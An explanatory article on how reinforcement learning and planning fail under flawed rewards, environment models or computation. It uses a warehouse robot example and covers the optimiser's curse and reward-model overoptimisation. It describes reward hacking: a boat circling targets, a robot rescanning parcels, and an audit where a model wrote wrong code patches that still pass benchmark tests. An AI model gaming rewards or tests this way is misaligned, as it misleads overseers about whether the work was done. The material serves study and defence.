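# How reinforcement learning and planning fail when the reward, the environment model or the computation is missing

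## What reinforcement learning and planning need in order to work

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program improves its choices by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. A planning program predicts where different courses of action would lead and picks the one with the best predicted score before acting. Engineers have used the two, separately and together, to play board games at superhuman level, control robots, organise logistics and train language models.

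Reinforcement learning and planning both search for whatever scores best, so both need a reward that captures what the designer wants, an environment model or, failing that, data about the environment, and enough computation to complete the search. An environment model is anything that predicts what happens after an action.

### A robot in a warehouse

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels from shelves to loading bays in a warehouse it shares with people and forklifts. Once a second, its software picks an *action*: drive forward, turn, wait, lift, put down or dock with the charger. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, the parcels waiting and the locations of the forklifts. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define a state as the smallest set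 of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. Which variables belong in the set depends on the job. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, but that the engine, tyres and suspension also matter for a racing car.

A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It usually involves chance, since a forklift may or may not pull out. After each transition, the software receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the designers award 10 points for a parcel at the right bay and deduct 0.05 for every second and 50 for a collision. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish.

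Policies compete on their *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counted less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a 10-point delivery one minute (60 steps) away counts for 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5.5 points, now. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 100. This sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) also interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the whole interaction ends at the next step.

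The choice of γ can decide what the robot does. Suppose the battery will run flat in twenty minutes, or 1,200 steps, and strand the robot, which carries a penalty of 50 points. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 50 × 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.0003 points, so training on that return gives the robot almost no incentive to recharge early. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps and the discounted penalty is about 15 points.

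### The decision process and the Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the reward R(s, a), and usually a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Murphy points out that one can always meet this condition by including the past in the state, though the state may then grow very large.

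The real robot cannot observe its state directly. It has a camera, a laser scanner and wheel counters, and two aisles of identical shelving look the same through all of them. A *partially observable Markov decision process* models this by treating the state as hidden and giving each state a probability of producing each observation. The best policy chooses actions using a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every state the robot might be in. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each observation. Murphy describes the exact calculation as "wildly intractable", so practitioners use substitutes. Some give the policy the last few observations in place of the state, and others use a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past. Murphy cautions that recurrent policies typically do not plan to gather information, because they don't represent uncertainty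 explicitly. A warehouse robot with such a policy would probably not make a detour to read an aisle sign.

When the state is visible, one equation characterises the best behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. This is the Bellman equation. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average worth of the states to which that action leads.

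At one junction in the warehouse, the robot must choose between two aisles. The left aisle always leads to a position worth 6 points. The right aisle leads to a position worth 8 with probability 0.7, and to a position worth 2 with probability 0.3, when a pallet blocks the way, for an average of 6.2. After discounting by 0.99 and subtracting 0.05 for the second that passes, left is worth 5.89 and right 6.09, so the planner chooses right. But if the pallet is actually there with probability 0.4, right is worth only 5.49, and an error of 0.1 in one probability has led the planner to the wrong aisle even though its arithmetic was correct.

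Planning uses an environment model, which supplies P and R, to solve the Bellman equation or approximate a solution near the current state. Learning by trial doesn't need P, because the world produces the next state each time the robot acts. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best next action. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raised the return. Murphy warns that methods that learn by trial may need very many interactions to reach a good policy, which is a serious problem when each interaction wears out a motor or endangers a forklift driver. A compromise is to learn an environment model from the data and then plan with it.

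### Absent, wrong and too weak

Each of the three requirements can fail in more than one way, and different failures need different fixes. The table shows what these failures look like in the warehouse.

| Requirement | Absent | Wrong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nobody can put a number on "don't get in people's way", so training cannot start | Points for parcels *scanned* at the bay, so the robot scans one parcel again and again | Points only for a full truck, which an untrained robot never loads |
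| Environment model or data | No simulator, no records and no permission to experiment | A simulator with dry floors, in a building where they are often wet | A week of records from the day shift only |
| Computation | No time to search before the next action is due, so a fixed rule decides | A learning method that settles on a poor policy, or on none, at any budget | A search that would find the good route in a minute but has a second |

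The "wrong" column deserves the most suspicion because training can appear to succeed despite the fault. An absent requirement visibly stops the project, and a weak one tends to produce a flat training curve or results that change from run to run. A wrong reward or environment model can produce a curve that climbs smoothly, since the optimiser raises the number that contains the mistake. The result is reward hacking (raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective) when the reward is wrong, and model exploitation (choosing a policy because the environment model errs in its favour) when the model is wrong.

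Computation can be "wrong" only in a looser sense. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge when an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and more computation alone does not fix this.

### How much the shortfalls can cost

A short derivation puts all of this on one scale. Let T(p) be the true value of policy p: the expected return it would earn in the real warehouse, scored by the true objective, that is, by what the designer wants whether or not anyone can write it down. Let S(p) be its estimated value: the return that the available reward and the available environment model or data imply for p, if someone worked it out in full. Suppose that for every policy under consideration the two differ by at most e. Suppose also that the search stops at a policy c whose estimated value is within o of the highest one. Call the truly best policy b. Then three things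 hold:

- T(c) ≥ S(c) − e, because the estimate for c is too high by at most e.
- S(c) ≥ S(b) − o, because c comes within o of the highest estimate, and b's estimate cannot exceed the highest.
- S(b) ≥ T(b) − e, because the estimate for b is too low by at most e.

Together, these give T(c) ≥ T(b) − 2e − o, so the chosen policy is at most 2e + o worse than the best one. If estimates are accurate to within 3 points and the search stops within 1 point of the top, the robot loses at most 7 points. It loses all 7 if the best policy looks 3 points worse than it is, the chosen one looks 3 points better than it is, and the search stops a full point short of the top.

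Faults in the reward or the environment model increase e, and a shortage of computation increases o. A sparse reward is correct, but untrained behaviour almost never receives it. It adds nothing to e but keeps o large because the search has nothing to guide it. A remedy for one term doesn't fix the other, so a faster computer lowers o but doesn't change e.

Because e is the largest error over all the policies considered, an environment model that is accurate on average can still have a large e. It also overstates the danger when policies share the same error. If the reward overrates every policy by 5 points, e is 5 but the ranking is still correct, because only errors in the differences between policies affect it. Small errors also accumulate along the horizon. A reward that is off by 0.05 on every step can shift the return by 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5 points at γ = 0.99 and 50 points at γ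 = 0.999. Lengthening the horizon so that the flat battery counted was the right decision, but it also multiplied by ten the damage that a small, persistent reward error could do.

The bound also does not cover policies that nobody considered. If waiting for a lift is best but the designers never allow the robot to do it, no improvement in e or o will make up for that restriction.

### The optimiser's curse

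So far e has been a fixed quantity. In practice it tends to grow with the number of options that the search compares.

If ten routes are equally good, and a planner's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the route with the highest estimate will look 1.54 points better than it is, on average. With a hundred routes the figure is 2.51, and with a thousand it is 3.24. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the maximum introduces a bias. This is called the optimiser's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). The same paper derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

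Real options are seldom equally good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on loops in which language models propose improvements and keep the ones that test well, gives a formula for the general case. Leaving aside errors common to all the candidates, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its value by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If the true values of the ten routes have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors do too, then h² is one half and σ is 1.41. On average, the winner looks 2.18 points better than a typical route but is actually 1.09 points better, so search still helps, but by half the measured amount.

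The curse can occur even with only one candidate. The same paper considers a single change that is harmful by some amount, measured with an error whose standard deviation equals the harm. In roughly 16% of cases, the change measures as an improvement and is adopted. In those cases, the measurement overestimates the change's value by about 1.53 times the harm on average.

However, an option can look better than it is and still be the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true mean from *regret*, the loss from not having picked the truly best option. With ten equally good routes, the gap is 1.54, but regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) studies a harder problem, in which true values can be anything and each estimate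 carries noise from its own known distribution. It measures regret against a chooser who sees the true values.

Overestimation can lead to regret when some options are noisier than others. Suppose the robot knows that one familiar route is worth exactly 1 point, and it has ten untried shortcuts that are really worth 0, each estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. A planner that picks the highest estimate will abandon the familiar route 82% of the time, because at least one shortcut will appear to be worth more than 1 point. With only one shortcut, it would do so 16% of the time. Searching more shortcuts therefore makes the outcome worse, and a better computer would not help.

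A fresh measurement of the winner exposes an overestimate caused by independent errors, but systematic errors are harder to detect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with three customary safeguards in place: the predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and separate samples are used for fitting and checking. Even so, the treatment that the model ranks highest has no benefit. The cause is misspecification, meaning that the model assumes the wrong form for the relation between treatment and outcome. Optimisation moves the decision to a region where data are sparse and the predictions are much worse than their average accuracy suggests. The example is stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables behaves similarly. In the warehouse example,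 re-running the winning policy in the same simulator will expose an overestimate due to chance, but not one due to the simulator's error about the wet floor.

The curse also affects the learning methods themselves. The Bellman equation contains a maximum, and Q-learning takes that maximum over its own noisy estimates at every update, so an overestimate in one state passes back to the states before it. Murphy calls this maximisation bias. One remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to score it.

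### Why board games were the friendly case

In chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), e can be zero. The true objective is to win, and the rules determine who has won. The rules are also a perfect environment model because they give the position after any move, without noise and with almost no computation. The remaining difficulty is o. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible states at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. The Bellman equation has one unknown for each state, so nobody will solve it exactly.

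AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, combined learning with search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started it from random play with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. A neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. For every move in training, Monte Carlo tree search simulated 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly and that the search had rarely tried. The only reward was the game's outcome, +1, 0 or −1. Training moved the network's estimates towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search.

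AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games of self-play, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program could be both general and strong, because a single design had mastered three different games.

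Silver and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this that is related to the optimiser's curse. A neural network occasionally makes large errors. Stockfish's alpha-beta search takes maxima and minima all the way up the tree, which carries the largest errors to the top. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. Consistent with this explanation, they found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than its opponents did, although they did not isolate averaging as the cause.

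MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, was not given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had it learn an environment model that predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the likely next moves, which are what a planner uses. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games. In Go, the learned environment model still worked when the search ran for ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training.

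MuZero met the second requirement with data instead of rules. It had no rulebook to search with, but it could play any number of real games, each with a true result at the end, and it still received the list of legal moves for the position actually on the board. In Atari video games, where it also set a record, it used 20 billion frames of play, which is over ten years' worth at 60 frames a second. Planning helped less there than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was perhaps because the learned environment model was less accurate. If so, in the terms of the bound, o had become small enough that e set the limit.

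### Where the requirements come under strain

Schrittwieser and colleagues write that planning could not be applied directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants because it relied on known rules or an accurate simulator. The warehouse robot mainly lacks an accurate simulator. At three minutes a delivery, one robot would need about 250 years to make as many deliveries as AlphaZero played games of chess. A simulator supplies experience faster but introduces its own errors. Gammelli and colleagues also stress that robots outside the factory inevitably meet situations that nobody can list in advance. Their account of classical automation suggests a remedy that involves no learning, in which engineers arrange the production line to prevent surprises. In the warehouse, fencing the forklifts out of the robot's aisles lowers e by changing the world to fit the environment model.

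Murphy gives clinical trials as an application, with the patient's features as the state and the treatment as the action. Outside trials, doctors are not allowed to try treatments at random to see what happens, so the data are records of what doctors chose and contain little about the alternatives. The reward that matters, years of healthy life, may also arrive long after the decision, and a laboratory value available in a week is only a proxy for it.

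Software work is nearly the opposite case. A program that writes code can run it thousands of times, and the computer supplies the transitions exactly. Trials are easy to repeat and mostly reversible, at least inside a closed test environment. The weak point is the reward. A test suite serves as the *verifier*, the program that checks an answer and returns the reward, and it checks only what somebody thought to test. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, insecure or not what was requested. With many trials and a great deal of computation, o can become very small, and nearly all of the remaining loss then comes from the gap between passing the tests and doing the job.

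## Writing a reward and testing it before training

A mismatch between the reward and the intended task is easiest to fix before training starts. A designer can first check whether any reward could express the aim, then test a draft reward by hand or with a short script.

### Can the aim be a reward at all?

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the different and larger claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that claim. Someone training a warehouse robot can ignore this dispute, which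 is about where intelligence comes from. The reward hypothesis matters more to them, because if it fails for the robot's task, adjusting the reward numbers will not help.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends on the current step and not on the history before it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist for three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

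Suppose the robot drives round a loop with two narrow passages, A and B, and can keep left or right in each. The forklift drivers don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it uses the same side in both. Left-left and right-right are therefore acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. The state is the robot's position, and its choice of side affects neither the time taken nor what comes next. The return is then a part earned in A plus a part earned in B, so

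return(left-left) + return(right-right) = return(left-right) + return(right-left),

because the same four parts appear on each side. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the sum on the left would have to be larger, which is impossible. This is an example from Abel and colleagues with the actions relabelled. They also mention a robot on a grid that may go in any direction provided it always goes the same way.

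Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent them if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility:

- The designer can compare any two options.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
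- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- If one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a discount factor but may not reverse it. The loop violates this axiom because left is the better choice in B if the agent keeps left in A, but the worse one if it keeps right in A.

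The designer can fix this by adding the side the robot used last to the state and deducting a point for every change of side. Both acceptable policies then score highest. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later resolved the original example with a simple construction of this kind. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another ordering of policies that no Markov reward can produce but a *reward machine* can. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly, so it also adds memory. Adding memory makes the state larger, and someone has to notice which piece of memory is missing.

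Some aims cannot be expressed as a reward even with a richer state. For example, a manager might want as many deliveries as possible, provided that near misses average no more than one a shift. If a fast policy makes 100 deliveries a shift with two near misses and a slow one makes 60 with none, the manager has to choose the slow one. But if a coin toss decides each shift whether the robot works or stays parked, the fast policy averages 50 deliveries and one near miss, which is allowed, and it beats the slow policy's 30 deliveries. Adding the same parked shifts to both policies has reversed the manager's preference, which violates the axiom about mixing. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a similar constraint. The manager could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each near miss. Any penalty above 20 deliveries favours the slow policy in both cases, so this gives a usable reward,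 but it changes the manager's instruction. To keep the original instruction, the designer needs a method that accepts constraints or several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several signals together can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies.

For small problems, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that calculates how often each acceptable policy visits every state, and does the same for each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and the neighbouring ones lower returns, and reports failure if there are none. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. Under nearly every setting, some sets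 had no suitable reward, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. The procedure needs exact transition probabilities, which are not available for a real warehouse. Another of their results is easier to apply there. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, so a reward that works on one floor plan needs checking on the next.

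### Rewards that disagree

Even when a suitable reward exists, the one that somebody writes down is usually a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two rewards *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies p and q such that

J₁(p) < J₁(q) and J₂(p) > J₂(q),

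where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement.

In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out one room can't reverse a ranking. But it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.1 and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.1 under both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

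Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a region where every action probability can shift slightly in any direction. If two rewards never put two policies in such a set in opposite orders, and neither reward gives every policy the same return, then they rank all the policies identically. To see why, suppose each policy is described by its discounted number of visits to every pair of state and action. Its return is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface. If two rewards rank policies differently, either their surfaces lie at different angles or their returns increase in opposite directions. In both cases, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal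 or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

A designer therefore cannot expect a simplified reward to be safe across all policies. The theorem guarantees that a disagreement exists, but it doesn't establish how large the disagreement is or how likely training is to find it. In the earlier loss bound, 2e + o, it rules out a perfect ranking but allows e to be tiny. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts harmless disagreements. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes would earn a poor proxy score if it solved climate change instead, but there is no need to worry that training will find that policy.

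*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what an operator wants to know. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A robot that ranks two mediocre routes in the wrong order is therefore not reward hacking unless it does worse than the robot it replaced.

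A safe second reward is easier to find when the set of policies is finite. For any reward, and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on a single line, there is a second, non-constant reward that never reverses the first reward's preferences but turns some of them into ties, or some ties into preferences. Skalse and colleagues claimed this for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the condition about the line is also needed. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and any second reward must order the pair the same way, reverse it or make it a tie, so it is equivalent to the first, hackable or constant. The paper calls the correction minor, and the condition is easy to meet with three or more reasonably varied policies. A company choosing among a dozen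 fixed delivery routines can therefore safely ignore some distinctions, though it still has to find out which ones.

### Three checks on a draft

A written reward will almost always disagree with the intended goal somewhere, so the practical task is to find the large disagreements that training could easily reach. The standard example is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit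 other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

The first check is to rank policies by hand. The designer lists about six policies, ranks them by preference and only then calculates their returns. If the returns put two policies in the wrong order, the draft reward and the true one are a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and the designer can examine how much the mistake matters. The list needs some policies that are busy but useless. For the boat, it might include winning, finishing last, waiting at the start and circling near some targets. If it contained only different ways of racing, the score might well pass the check, because a boat that completes the course hits targets on the way.

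Those are hard to think of, so the next step is to look for them deliberately. For each term in the reward, the designer asks how to collect it with as little effort and as often as possible without doing the job. In CoastRunners, the warning sign was that targets came back, though this is easier to see with hindsight. A short script that drove the boat in circles would have shown, without any training, how many points a minute that earned. In the warehouse, the designer who asks the same question would find that the robot can scan one parcel again and again. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as a bonus for progress that changed which policy was best. Bonuses can do this unless they have a restricted form called *potential-based*.

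The last check concerns units and weights. The boat's score was in points per target, but the aim was in finishing times and places, and nobody had specified how to convert between them. The warehouse reward does put deliveries and collisions on one scale, so its weights can be checked. A parcel earns 10 points and a collision loses 50. At three minutes a delivery, saving 20 seconds by dashing through a crossing is worth about one point, so dashing increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below about 2%. If the manager would not accept one collision in every fifty dashes, the collision penalty is too small.

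The deduction of 0.05 points a second gives the robot no reason to hurry, because a robot that runs all day incurs it whatever it does. The deduction affects the ranking only if something can end the rollout early. If a collision does, and γ = 0.999, the deductions for standing idle forever add up to 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 points, which equals the penalty for a collision. A robot that has not yet learned to deliver anything then scores no worse by crashing than by standing idle. With γ = 0.99, the deductions add up to only 5 points, so crashing is clearly worse. The longer horizon that made the flat battery count also changed the relative weight of every other term, so this check is worth repeating after any change to γ.

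Rough weights are sometimes good enough. If the three rooms in the house are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the last, which is worth more than the other two combined. Skalse and colleagues informally conclude that a proxy can safely leave out details if, together, they matter less than any single detail it includes.

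A reward that passes all three checks may still be unsafe, because a hand-made list covers only a few of the possible policies and a strong optimiser will reach states that no designer thought of. The checks are worth doing because they take an afternoon, while a failed training run may take weeks.

### Automatic verifiers are rewards too

When a program, called a verifier, checks a language model's answer and returns 1 or 0, that program is the reward and deserves as much suspicion as any other reward. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that some verifiers tend to accept wrong answers while others tend to reject right ones.

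Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation or format. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests also tend to accept incorrect programs. Formal proof checkers can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

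If errors occur at random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. The model learns from the difference, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the judge. But Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions and the trained model still solved 72% of a maths test, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. An audit should therefore include an attempt to cheat the checker as well as a count of its errors on ordinary answers.

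Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, a program must write a patch (a change to the code), which is judged by running the project's tests. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass, and ran each one against the tests in an isolated container. A task counted as hackable if any of these patches passed. Of 49 usable tasks, 14 (about 29%) were hackable. The model succeeded on nine at the first attempt and on five more in two further rounds, in which it was shown why its earlier patches had failed. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training, 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result were hackable, with only one attempt at each.

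Both figures are probably too low, because a stronger or more patient attacker would find more holes. They also come from small samples, and the 49 tasks cover only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. To see whether the weakness matters outside the audit, Rajan compared the results of 134 models that others had submitted to the benchmark. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the models' pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks. The direction is convincing, since 123 of the 134 models did better on the hackable tasks. But the reported margin of error of about 2 points is too narrow, because all the models were tested on the same 49 tasks and any peculiarity of the 14 hackable ones affects every comparison.

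Rajan also cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement that 59.4% of the frequently failed problems it had examined in the same benchmark had flawed tests. Those tests rejected correct solutions, which is a different fault. A benchmark can have both faults, and fixing one may make the other worse.

Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks that had scored poorly on a composite measure of quality, a group chosen differently from the 14 hackable tasks. A language model wrote extra tests to block the known cheats, and a second model, which judged whether the tests would work, approved the repairs to 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests against the reference solution, the patch known to be correct. Six wrongly rejected it. One of them required a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them.

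So Rajan required every new test to pass on the reference solution before it went to the judge. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed this check. The next step was to request replacements, and 9 of the 11 tasks were eventually repaired. Without the replacements, only 3 would have been. A plain request for more tests worked as well as an elaborate one.

The gate is simple and takes little computation, and it is probably worth copying for anyone who generates tests automatically. However, it catches only tests that reject the reference solution, so a test can pass the gate and still reject a different correct patch. The final procedure also still relied on the judge's opinion of whether a new test blocked the cheat, when running the cheating patch against the test would have shown this directly. Rajan does not claim that models trained on the repaired tasks turn out better, and proposes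 a comparison with equal computation as the next step.

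## What optimisation does to a wrong reward

A designer's checks will miss some faults in the reward, and training then searches for them far more thoroughly than any person could. Typically, the true objective improves along with the proxy reward at first, levels off, and then declines while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Why a proxy works at first

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for every scan at the loading bay, even if it has already scanned that parcel. An untrained robot rarely reaches the bay, so anything that improves its driving or grip increases both scans and deliveries. A skilled robot makes 20 deliveries an hour, and better driving can add little more. But a robot that parks at the bay and scans the same parcel every five seconds makes 720 scans an hour. Once the robot happens to scan a parcel twice during training, further training can increase the proxy reward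 36-fold, and each step towards more rescanning reduces deliveries.

Scans really were a good measure of deliveries among the policies that the robot tried early on. Optimisation changed which policies it tried.

Random error alone would not cause this reversal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward rises linearly with the proxy. The gain is smaller than the proxy indicates, which is the optimiser's curse again, but the policy still improves. The true reward falls only if the errors grow or cluster where optimisation leads.

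### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in language models using *reward models*, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the score from the 6-billion-parameter model. To optimise, they used either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

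They measured how far each method had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in eight, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. It comes very close to this limit when ties are rare, but common ties lower it. If the language model always writes the same answer, for example, choosing among n copies leaves the policy unchanged, so the divergence is zero.

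Let d be the square root of the divergence. Under best-of-n, the gain in true score followed the curve

d(a − bd),

where a is the rate at which the true score rises at first and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The peak is at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it comes at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 148 samples.

| Samples (n) | d | Gain in true score |
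|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples and the decline after the peak is slow, so stopping anywhere between 10 and 1,000 samples loses at most a sixth of the possible gain. The shape of the curve has good support, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

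Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b ln d), and needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Larger proxies and more training data both improved true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Adding training data raises the peak slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the peak's height to a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, for M from 600 to 300,000. If this formula continued to hold, a second improvement as large as the one over that range would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar curve for methods that train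 a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and correcting for the length of answers did not remove it.

The 2022 experiments used a neural network's scores as the true reward, so the curves show only how one network's scores diverge from another's. People may disagree with a reward model in other ways.

### Rare, enormous errors

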